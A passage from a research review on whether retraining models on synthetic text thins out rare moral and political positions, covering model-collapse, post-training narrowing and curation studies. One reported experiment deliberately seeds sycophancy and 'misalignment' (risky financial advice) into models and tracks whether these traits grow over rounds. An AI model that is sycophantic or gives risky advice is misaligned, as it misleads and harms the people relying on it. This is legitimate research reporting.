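The noise made some T-shirts look just enough like bags for the classifier to label them as bags, so the bag share of the recycled images rose from 21.8% to 24.0% on average. The noise also made typical bags less typical, and their share of the recycled images fell from 6.5% to 2.8%.

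The number of bags was misleading here, but an overall quality score did show the damage. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones in a classifier's internal features, worsened from 12.3 to 20.5.

By analogy, a moral position could keep its label while its characteristic arguments disappear. Suppose a classifier labels 2% of a model's answers about the murderer at the door as Kantian in every round. Early answers might give the arguments that a right to lie would undermine contracts, or that truthfulness is a duty to oneself. Later answers might contain only the claim that honesty matters a great deal, and the classifier might still label them Kantian. The count would hold steady even though the model had stopped presenting Kant's reasons. This is only an analogy, because the researchers deliberately added noise to pictures and nobody did anything comparable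 to arguments. It does suggest that anyone who counts positions should also check which arguments the counted answers contain.

### When exact copying is too optimistic

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to forecast this kind of loss without running long chains. They trained many single models on sets with different numbers of bags and recorded what each model generated. From these one-round results, they calculated the chance that typical bags would fall below half their reference share by round 6. They fixed the forecasts before running between 192 and 576 real chains for each setting. For comparison, they made forecasts that assumed each model copies the proportions in its training data exactly, apart from any effect of the added noise.

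| Real images out of 128 | Noise | Chains that fell below half | Forecast from single rounds | Forecast from exact copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | no | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Predictions that assumed exact copying were too optimistic in every setting, by a factor of about two where there was no noise. One reason is that training itself adds randomness. Two models trained on sets with the same number of bags won't generate bags equally often, and Zhang and colleagues show that this variation adds to the usual sampling error in the next round's count. Drift formulas that assume exact copying leave this variation out, so they may understate how far a rare position's share drifts, even if the average pass-on rate is 1.

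Rarer categories fared worse. In 16 other settings without noise, bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real images, and their chance of falling below half exceeded 20% in 15 of those settings. At 1.25%, a training set of 128 images contains fewer than two bags on average, so losses this frequent are not surprising. A language model's training corpus is far larger, but it may contain just as few texts defending an obscure position.

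### Biographies and the gender gap

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured bias in a language model trained on its own output. They first trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set of biographies, trained it further on that set, discarded the set and had the model write another.

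They tested two ways of writing the new biographies. In the *seeded* version, each one opened with the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so nearly half of the text in each round was still written by humans. In the *few-shot* version, the model saw three human examples and wrote the whole biography. A control model kept training on the original human biographies.

Proskurina and colleagues measured bias by giving each model real biographies from a held-out set and asking it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy on men and women in each profession, then combined the differences into a single gap in percentage points. The first training round used human text in all three cases.

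| Training round | Gap, human text only | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 6 | not run | 19.4 | 13.5 |

With human text alone, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points. It grew in both synthetic versions, but in the few-shot version it then shrank almost to where it started. By then, that model's accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general multiple-choice exam had dropped to about chance. Its gap may have narrowed because it got worse at the task for everyone. The tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so some of the movement could be noise.

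The gap between male and female nurses is this study's closest example of the loss of a minority. Men made up about 9% of the nurses in the evaluation data. After the first round, the model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses. By the end of the seeded version, the gap was 43 points, and the model was misclassifying many more male nurses as physicians. The gap for interior designers, however, narrowed from 30 points to 21.

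Perplexity did not track the bias. By the fifth training round, perplexity had fallen from 16.1 to 12.0 with human text and to 11.5 in both synthetic versions. The bias gap at that point was 12.6 with human text, and 20.4 and 13.9 in the two synthetic versions.

However, Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on the text each model had just trained on. A model's own output is usually easy to predict, so a low score there is little evidence of how well the model still predicted human writing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used held-out human text in a loop where each model trained only on the previous model's output. After five rounds, the perplexity of a 160-million-parameter model was 2.13 times that of a control trained on fresh real text, and the ratio for a two-billion-parameter model was 1.46. Held-out perplexity might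 have risen in the biography experiment too, though the human openings in the seeded version would have limited the increase.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that, at least for some rounds, training on synthetic text can worsen a bias that training on human text does not worsen. It is weaker evidence that this happens while average test loss stays healthy, because nobody measured it.

### A score that rewards missing words

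In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) found that diffusion language models can even get better perplexity scores because rare words are missing from their output. These models produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps, instead of writing one token at a time. The largest version of one such model, ELF, used common words at almost the human rate but the rarest words at only 0.30 times the human rate.

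The usual checks did not detect this. *Generative perplexity* measures how predictable the generated text is to another model, here GPT-2. GPT-2 gives rare words a low probability, so text that avoids them scores better. For the smallest ELF model, more refinement steps improved the score from 44.5 to 19.0, while the repetition of four-word phrases increased twelvefold. Word-frequency entropy also looked normal, because common words dominate it.

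The study has no retraining loop, so it is not evidence of collapse. Average test loss penalises a model for considering a rare word unlikely when people write it, whereas generative perplexity penalises the model for writing a rare word itself. In a report on synthetic text, "perplexity" can therefore mean a score that rewards losing rare content. The finding doesn't show whether bounded test loss protects that content.

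### Which experiments kept the old data?

Only the theorem and the bell-curve simulations by Wang and colleagues fully accumulate data. Their language experiment mixes in some real text and carries the model's weights forward from round to round. They treat this as a form of accumulation, but a model can forget what it learned from earlier text that a data pool would keep. The other loops mix in some real data or human openings, or let the human data run out. The missing glasses in the face models are still the only sign of a rare feature fading while data accumulated, and test loss also rose there.

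| Experiment | Data workflow | Average or headline measure | Measure of variety, bias or the tail | Did they part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, TinyStories | Synthetic share rises to 100% by round 4 | Held-out perplexity eventually explodes | Entropy halves at a median of round 4 | For about two rounds |
| Zhang, GPT-2 | 10% real text mixed in | Perplexity 30.9 → 29.7 | Entropy 3.48 → 2.21 | Yes, though entropy was recovering |
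| Wang and colleagues, GPT | 10% fresh real text mixed in | Held-out perplexity improves | Entropy and distinct word sequences hold | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST with noise | 72 fresh real images in every 128 | Bag count holds; Fréchet distance worsens | Typical bags fall to 57% of their reference share | From the bag count only |
| Proskurina and colleagues, seeded | Replace, with human openings | Perplexity on own training text 16.1 → 10.6 | Gender gap 13.2 → 19.4 | Yes, but without a held-out score |
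| Proskurina and colleagues, few-shot | Replace, with human examples in the prompt | Perplexity on own training text 16.1 → 11.3 | Gender gap 13.2 → 18.8 → 13.5 | In the early rounds, without a held-out score |
| Yang and Pan, ELF | No retraining | Perplexity of generated text improves with more steps | Rarest words at 0.30 times the human rate | Yes, but not through retraining |

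## Do current models pass minority positions on at their original rate?

Current models probably don't pass minority positions on at their original rate in the answers they give by default, although nobody has measured this for a rare moral position. Chatbots tend to give common answers more often than people do, and people then choose which of those answers to publish or train on. Both effects lower the rate, which largely determines whether a minority position's share of the training data holds or shrinks as the data grows.

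Most of the retraining loops described so far used models that had only been trained to predict text. Chatbots also go through *post-training*. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and then use preference optimisation, which trains it on judgments about which of several answers is better. Chatbots presumably write most of the synthetic text that reaches the web, so their tendencies affect the pool more than those of models that have only been pretrained.

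### Verdicts and reasons on everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of human and model answers. It uses posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, which the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite in neutral language. Because models may have memorised the originals, the researchers kept only the 7.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the conduct acceptable.

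At a sampling temperature of 1, OpenAI's models came closest, with an average gap of about 25 percentage points. A panel that pooled all ten models did slightly better, at 22 points. The panel's gap grew to 29 points at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

The gap was widest where people disagreed most. On dilemmas that split the commenters almost evenly, it was about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models, which often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". If commenters split 50–50, a gap of 34 points means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time and the other 16%, about a third as often as the commenters do.

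Models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but this is weak evidence that rare verdicts survive. If 95% of commenters call something acceptable and 5% don't, a model that always answers "acceptable" is only 5 percentage points off, yet it never gives the minority verdict. Like average test loss, this measure barely changes when a model loses a rare answer.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used a classifier to extract the moral values that each explanation appealed to, then grouped these into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists, so the models mostly cited the values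 that people cite most, and cited the others much less often than people did.

Honesty, the value closest to Kant's position on the murderer at the door, made up a larger share of the models' mentions (4.7%) than of people's (3.5%). But many people who value honesty would still lie to a murderer, so we can't infer from these shares how often a model would treat honesty as overriding.

Russo and colleagues recovered much of the range with a different prompt. For each query, they drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people cited them on that topic, and told the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. The share of mentions going to the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

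The 5-point figure is surprisingly low. With 32 verdicts on an evenly split dilemma, a model with exactly the right probabilities would still miss the observed split by about 7 points on average, by chance. Contested dilemmas may have drawn more comments than most, which would reduce this error. The method also requires data in advance on how often people cite each value, and here that data came from the same forum. The result is good evidence that models *can* produce more varied moral answers, but ordinary users rarely write prompts like this, so we can't infer much from it about what models add to the web.

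### Which part of training narrows the answers?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular checkpoints, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

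SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These changes matched the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

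Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, so its tendency to avoid taking sides passed to another model through ordinary training data. Such a tendency can make answers on both sides of a debate less common. For example, "it depends" could replace Kantian answers without making the opposite view more common.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal and attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. But with one method, SimPO, support on climate change rose by 27 points, and shifts of that size could easily eliminate a rare position.

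To test this explanation, they created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, moved the small Llama model 53 points toward support on immigration. Another method, PPO, left support unchanged, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When the opposing answers were marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because opposition was rare after SFT. So DPO may strengthen a common stance more easily than it revives a rare one.

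### When the training shares are known

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a pass-on rate in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the share of each view in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and wrote 25 paraphrases of each question. They then built training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They put three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards some of a model's own sampled answers over others.

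After SFT, the models favored the majority side by 13 to 17 points more than the training data did. This doesn't show that the minority's pass-on rate is below 1, because the score counts only the answer each model ranks highest. If 70% of the examples on every question take the Democratic side, a model that copies the shares perfectly will give the Democratic answer 70% of the time but rank it first on nearly every question, for a score close to 100%. If the two sides' answers are mixed at random among the paraphrases, perfect copying would register as amplification of about 21 points on average, more than SFT produced.

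Liu and colleagues also tried a score based on each model's full set of probabilities, and still found amplification. But that score measures how close those probabilities are to each group's survey answers. If Democrats split 60–40 on a question and Republicans 40–60, a model that copies a 60–40 training mixture matches the Democrats exactly and again scores 100%. So neither score can show that the pass-on rate is below 1.

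Their confidence measure is more informative, and runs from 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options to 1 when it puts it all on one answer. The table shows average confidence when half of the training examples supported each side. The last column converts this to the probability of the less likely answer, assuming two options per question. Some questions had more, so it is only a rough guide.

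| Post-training | Confidence | Probability of the less likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | below 0.25 | above 21% |
| SFT, then GRPO | about 0.5 | about 11% |
| SFT, then DPO | about 0.7 | about 5% |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | nearly 0.8 | about 3% |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | above 0.9 | below 1.3% |

The training data gave both answers about equally often, so a model that copied it faithfully would give each about 50% of the time. Models stayed closest to that split after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference optimisation after SFT pushed them much further toward a single answer per question.

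The sequence in the bottom row also had the lowest amplification on average, between 0.2 and 8.4 points. The two results are compatible. A model can look balanced overall by giving the Democratic answer to half the questions and the Republican answer to the other half, yet almost never vary its answer to any particular question. An audit that averages over many moral questions could therefore miss that the Kantian answer to one of them has disappeared.

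Some of these preferences were hard to undo. Another round of SFT on balanced data restored equal agreement with the two groups from every starting point, but after SFT, DPO and GRPO in sequence, 4 of 11 Llama models could not reach equal agreement, whatever mixture the final stage used. Adding human examples of a neglected view may therefore help less if preference optimisation follows.

The preferences also spread through text that contained no opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer questions on grade-school maths, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of their teacher's leaning in every combination of teacher, student and dataset. Counting the Kantian essays in a data pool would not detect this kind of influence.

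### Losing the default answer and losing the argument

A model may stop giving a view by default but still be able to argue for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training that removes a view from a model's default answers also makes the model worse at arguing for it. The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and duty to a group. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 to pick the same side every time, then tested them on new questions.

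The table gives averages for Llama-3.1. Its last column shows the same models after brief extra training in matching answers to the values they express. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After matching practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Picks whichever side the prompt requests | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
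| Identifies which answer fits which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text with no instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text when told to argue the other side (7 = fully does so) | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 (average for both sides) |

On multiple-choice questions, the models appeared to lose the other side completely. In free text, their answers still leaned toward it when the prompt asked for it, though less strongly than before. The brief extra training then restored steerability without removing the new default, which suggests the one-sided training had mostly made the other view inaccessible instead of erasing it. But the prompts for matching answers resembled those for requesting a side, so the recovery may partly reflect practice with that kind of prompt.

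This training was deliberately extreme, since every example favored the same side. Dierking and colleagues also tested annotators who disagreed, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. They simulated annotators who favored one side on 75% of the questions. Under the strongest training pressure, the language model ranked that side first on 93% of new questions, about the same as with unanimous annotators. With a 55–45 split, it ranked that side first on 70%. Under the weakest pressure, the results for the three groups of annotators were between 47% and 58%, with no clear shift toward the trained side.

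The reward model did much of the narrowing. After training on the 75–25 data, it gave the majority's side the higher score on nearly every question, including most of those where the annotators had favored the other side. RLHF then magnifies any difference in score. If Δ is how much higher the majority answer scores and β is the training pressure, the ideal result of the training is

new odds of the minority answer = old odds · e^(−βΔ)

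If βΔ is 2.3, an answer given 2% of the time falls to about 0.2%. Increasing β shrinks the minority answer's share further, even if people only slightly preferred the other answer.

Dierking and colleagues propose penalizing a model when its mix of stances departs from a target the developer sets. They prove that, with a fixed penalty, any view with a positive share in the target keeps a positive share however strong the reward pressure becomes, though that share can be very small. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix closer to its target while the model kept learning to score well on a different value.

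### When people choose which outputs to keep

Even if a model expressed each moral position at its original rate, the next training set could still contain those positions in the wrong proportions. The accumulation theorems assume that each synthetic batch is an unfiltered sample from the latest model, so its errors average zero. If people or software keep some kinds of output more often than others, the errors favor the same kinds each time and add up.

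Suppose a model gives the Kantian answer exactly 2% of the time and writes 10,000 answers about the murderer. A quality filter accepts 60% of the majority answers and 30% of the Kantian ones.

| | Generated | Accepted | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | 200 | 60 | 1.01% |
| Majority | 9,800 | 5,880 | 98.99% |

The pass-on rate is about 0.5, even though every accepted answer is a genuine sample and the model's excess loss on the question is zero. Generating a million answers instead of 10,000 would make the 1.01% figure more precise but would not raise it. If the same filter ran in every round, the Kantian share of the pool would shrink just as it does when the models themselves halve it.

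The filter could remove Kantian essays without being designed to. It might reward a confident, mainstream tone, or a safety classifier might flag essays that recommend telling a murderer the truth. Developers may also run the same filter over their human text, which would leave the archive only 1% Kantian before the first model trained on it.

Users make similar selections. The image generator Midjourney has offered four pictures for each prompt, and a dataset called JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed loops of this kind. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, a measure of how much people like that output. The next model's probability for an output x is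 then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) = average of K·e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + Σ e^r(xᵢ)]

The sum covers the other K − 1 outputs on offer, and the average is over random draws of them. H(x) is a pass-on rate. If users who see one answer of each kind pick the majority answer twice as often as the Kantian one, the pass-on rate for a 2% Kantian share falls as users see more answers. It is 0.67 with two answers and 0.58 with four, and with very many it approaches 0.51, the same as for the filter.

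Ferbach and colleagues study the case where every model trains only on the selected outputs. They prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, and that this variance eventually vanishes. Only outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model. Kantian answers would therefore disappear if users liked all of them even slightly less than the best alternatives. If users judged the writing and not the conclusion, the best Kantian essays could tie for the highest reward and survive.

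They also show that, when users choose from very many outputs, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as a single round of RLHF in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model is set to 1/*t*. Ordinary users who share their favorite outputs can therefore have the same effect as preference optimisation, even if no developer trains a reward model. The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, so they don't account for positions lost by chance.

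Now suppose a fixed fraction f of each training set is real data, with the original distribution p. The update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = f · p(x) + (1 − f) · pₜ(x) · H(x)

In this case, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence stays bounded and that, if the loop starts from the real distribution, the average of e^r stays above its original level in every later round. A model that matched human writing exactly would now move away from it in the next round, unless people liked every output equally.

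The formula also implies a lower bound that the paper doesn't state. Because the second term is never negative, a position always keeps at least a fraction f of its original share, however harsh the selection. If 10% of each training set is human text, the Kantian share can't fall below 0.2%. The share could therefore fall nearly tenfold while divergence stays bounded.

Experiments on images show the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on user-preferred pictures from ten categories produced more and more airplanes, the category with the highest reward. Mixing in real pictures moved the output back toward the real proportions, but a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model against people who deliberately selected bad examples.

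People's preferences may also change in response to what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to Ferbach and colleagues' model. Without real data, an output takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead and users already like it enough. With enough real data in every round, the loop settles into the same state wherever it starts, but the minority share in that state can still be well below the original.

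### Some narrowing is useful, and some gaps are ambiguous

A drop in a minority position's share can be harmless. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, point out that post-training should make text less toxic and more accurate, which naturally reduces the range of likely answers. Some of the 2% of human texts that take Kant's side may be jokes or provocations. If post-training removed those and kept the serious defences, the share would fall but readers would lose little. The studies of stances and verdicts don't distinguish this kind of drop from a loss of serious defences.

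We can't work out the pass-on rate from a gap between human and model answers either, because outsiders seldom know how common each position was in a commercial model's training data. Russo and colleagues compared models with people who commented on one forum in the second half of 2024. If those commenters were more divided than the people who wrote the training text, a model could reproduce the positions in its data at their original rates and still show a large gap. The pass-on rate could also be lower than the gap suggests.

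Peter and colleagues get around this by comparing each post-trained model with its base version, the model before post-training. They asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and sampling 50 answers to each. They argue that this method is more likely to understate the narrowing than overstate it, since a base model has already lost some of the variety in its training data. But base models also produce irrelevant text that can be mistaken for diversity, so the researchers counted only terms related to climate.

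Base models are difficult to question in other formats. When Liu and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions before any post-training, the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of its content. Their answers therefore don't measure how often the models pass on minority positions.

To measure this directly, researchers would need training data in which each position's share is known, with some shares as low as 2%. They would also need to sample free-text answers from models at each stage of post-training and count how often each position appears. Liu and colleagues controlled the shares, but their smallest minority was 10% and their main score used only each model's top answer. Bhatia and colleagues sampled free text and estimated the stances in the training data, but they averaged over whole topics, so a rare answer to a single question would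 barely affect the average.

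## What happens to moral and political positions over repeated rounds of retraining?

The experiments closest to testing moral positions track personality traits and political leanings over repeated retraining. The models mostly drifted toward what they already tended to write. Only one study compared political drift with and without the old human text, and keeping that text reduced the drift. None of these experiments tracks labelled moral positions in an accumulating pool, or any position as rare as the Kantian answer in our running example.

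Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) deliberately gave models a trait and checked whether it grew or faded in later rounds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Bias Amplification*, 2024), a different group from the Wang, Niu and Li who ran the 50-round Wikipedia experiment, retrained GPT-2 on political news. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, 2025) used tweets by US senators.

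| Study | Models | Rounds | Training data in each round | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Up to 20 | The latest model's output | Average trait score on 12 prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 10 | The latest output alone, with some real articles, or with all earlier data | Share of articles in each political category |
| Kovač and colleagues | Four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 20 | A sample from a growing pool that also gains new human tweets | Political lean of 250 generated tweets |

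### Seeded traits mostly hold or fade

When Roe and colleagues trained models on earlier models' output, a trait usually stayed level or faded. They therefore chose the word "idempotent", which describes an operation that changes nothing further when repeated. They studied seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which they seeded with risky financial advice.

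In the supervised fine-tuning runs, Roe and colleagues first trained a model on a small set of examples that all showed a given trait. This seeded model then answered questions about everyday problems, the next model was trained on its answers, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored each model for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

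Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup often stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also reran some settings in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same seeded model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model.

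More data made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 generated answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant. With enough seed examples, the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles, even though later training sets included none of those original examples. A trait that lost a tenth of its strength each cycle would have only 12% left after 20 cycles, so this one must have kept nearly all of its strength from each cycle to the next.

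Roe and colleagues ran a similar test with free-form documents, which are closer to web text. The models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Of 270 trials with three of the traits, 12 (about 4%) showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each model trained on 30 documents but not when it trained on 50.

When the supervised and document runs amplified a trait, the writing also tended to get worse. One model reached roughly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by answering almost entirely in lucky emojis. Developers would notice that, but they might miss a trait that faded while the writing stayed fluent.

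The lack of amplification is somewhat reassuring for a minority moral position, because majority views that routinely grew stronger with each round would crowd out the alternatives. But every seed example showed the seeded trait, whereas in our running example only 2% of the texts take Kant's position and the rest reject it. Sampling that favors common answers would preserve a trait that dominates the training data but remove a 2% position from the same data. A bliss score that holds for 20 cycles is therefore compatible with a pass-on rate well below 1 for a rare view.

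The score is also an average of intensity across answers, so a model might get 40 by expressing misanthropy strongly in some answers or mildly in all of them. Someone would have to count the answers that express the view to tell whether it is becoming rarer.

### What restarting from the original model does

In most of these runs, Roe and colleagues started each cycle from the original model and fine-tuned it on the latest synthetic data, which replaced the old data. A trait that faded was therefore returning to the level the original model showed before any seeding.

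The original model therefore acts as an anchor, much as fresh human text does in the earlier formula for a position's long-run share. Roe and colleagues didn't measure how strong the anchor was.

Restarting from the original model each round protects views that model already held and works against views found only in the new data. If the original model sometimes gives the Kantian answer, each restart brings that tendency back. But if Kantian essays appear only in the fine-tuning data, the model has to learn the position again after each restart, from whatever share of the data those essays still make up.

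A developer who pretrains a new model on web text full of earlier models' output cannot restart from an original untouched by that output. The human text in the pool has to limit drift, and how well it does so depends on how much of it each model trains on and how accurately the model learns it.

Carrying the weights over between rounds did not by itself make traits grow. In one document experiment, Roe and colleagues kept training the same Qwen model instead of restarting it and found no significant amplification. The clear exception was preference training, where traits did grow.

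### Repeated preference training

In the preference runs, Roe and colleagues used DPO to train on 40 to 160 pairs of answers per cycle, marking the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. This represents users who always like the newest model best. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights.

Bliss and superstitious optimism rose reliably across many settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy, the trait closest to a moral outlook, rose moderately with little loss of coherence, and misalignment hardly rose. When Roe and colleagues instead restarted every cycle from the original model, misanthropy did not rise significantly. With restarts, a trait grew only in the setting that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

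If the preferred answers contain even slightly more of a trait than the rejected ones, each round of retraining can push the model further in the same direction. Roe and colleagues point out that this difference can be too small to show up in the trait score.

A minority view could become rarer in the same way. If the latest model gives the Kantian answer slightly less often than the original does, and users prefer the latest model's answers for any reason, continued preference training could lower the Kantian share each time. This is an inference from how the method works, because the experiment tracked traits that researchers had added, not views that were already rare.

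The output also became *more* varied in these runs. Roe and colleagues measured a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, which rose as the trait grew and fell in the runs where the writing later became incoherent. A developer who monitored only variety could therefore miss one attitude spreading through the output.

### Political news, with and without the old articles

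Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test of the effect of keeping old data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated a synthetic version of every article, and they trained the next model on those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds.

To write each synthetic article, the models received the title and then successive 64-token blocks of the human article, and generated the next 64 tokens after each. A third of the prompts in every round therefore came from left-leaning articles. But the models always chose the most likely token (a temperature of zero), so randomness could not produce less likely continuations.

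A classifier trained on other articles sorted the output into left, centre and right. Right-leaning articles made up the following shares.

| Stage | Right-leaning share |
|---|---|
| Human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning on the human articles | 53.7% |
| Replace, peak in the sixth round | 67.6% |
| 10% real articles in every round, tenth round | 41.9% |
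| Accumulate, tenth round | 42.7% |

When each round's training data replaced the previous round's, the share of right-leaning articles the models wrote rose until the sixth round and then levelled off. Keeping 10% of the real articles, or accumulating the data from every round, prevented most of the loss in text quality and reversed the political drift. Both methods left the right-leaning share lower than it was after the first round of fine-tuning, though still higher than in the human articles.

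The left-leaning articles are more relevant to thinning. Wang and colleagues say that centrist articles stayed at about 35% throughout the replace run, which leaves about 11% for the left in the first fine-tuned model. Left-leaning articles were a third of the human data, so their pass-on rate was also about a third. By the sixth round, right-leaning and centrist articles made up practically all the output. Left-leaning articles had nearly vanished, even though left-leaning human text still prompted a third of the output.

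We can't tell from the right-leaning share what happened to left-leaning output in the two runs that kept real articles. If 42.7% of the output is right-leaning, the other 57.3% could be split fairly evenly between centre and left, or it could be nearly all centrist. The right-leaning share's return toward balance is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the scarcest category recovered.

Accumulation also involved much more training. By the tenth round, the pool held eleven batches, and each model passed over it five times. Longer training can help a model reproduce its data more faithfully, as Taori and Hashimoto found with toxic sentences. But the run with 10% real articles trained on far less text and ended at nearly the same share. Real articles made up a similar proportion of the accumulated pool in the final round, 9%, so their presence explains the improvement better than the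 longer training does.

Deliberate overfitting was less effective. When Wang and colleagues trained for 25 passes instead of five, the drift was smaller in early rounds but not in later ones, and the text got worse.

Some of the apparent drift under replace may be classifier error. The classifier scored well on human articles (F1 of 0.92, on a 0 to 1 accuracy scale), but by the tenth round the synthetic articles were largely incoherent. If the classifier tends to label broken text as right-leaning, the share of articles labeled right-leaning would rise as quality fell. One example suggests the drift was at least partly real. An NBC News article described the electoral dilemma behind Donald Trump's immigration policy. The first synthetic version dropped the criticism and replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants". By the fourth round, the text was mostly praise for Trump's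 character.

Perplexity fell in the replace run while the writing deteriorated. But Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on the generated articles, so, as in the biography experiment, it doesn't show how well the models still predicted human writing.

Each setup was also a single chain of eleven models, so we can't say how much the results would vary if the chains were repeated. Chance could explain the small gap between 41.9% and 42.7%. It is less likely to explain the gap of about 25 points between those figures and the peak under replace.

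### A training set with only centrist articles

Wang and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their December 2025 version that bias amplification persists even when researchers prevent model collapse. Holistic AI, where several of them work, states in its web summary, *Bias Amplification*, that none of the team's strategies stopped the bias from growing. Neither statement fits the balanced run above, where keeping real data reduced the right-leaning share.

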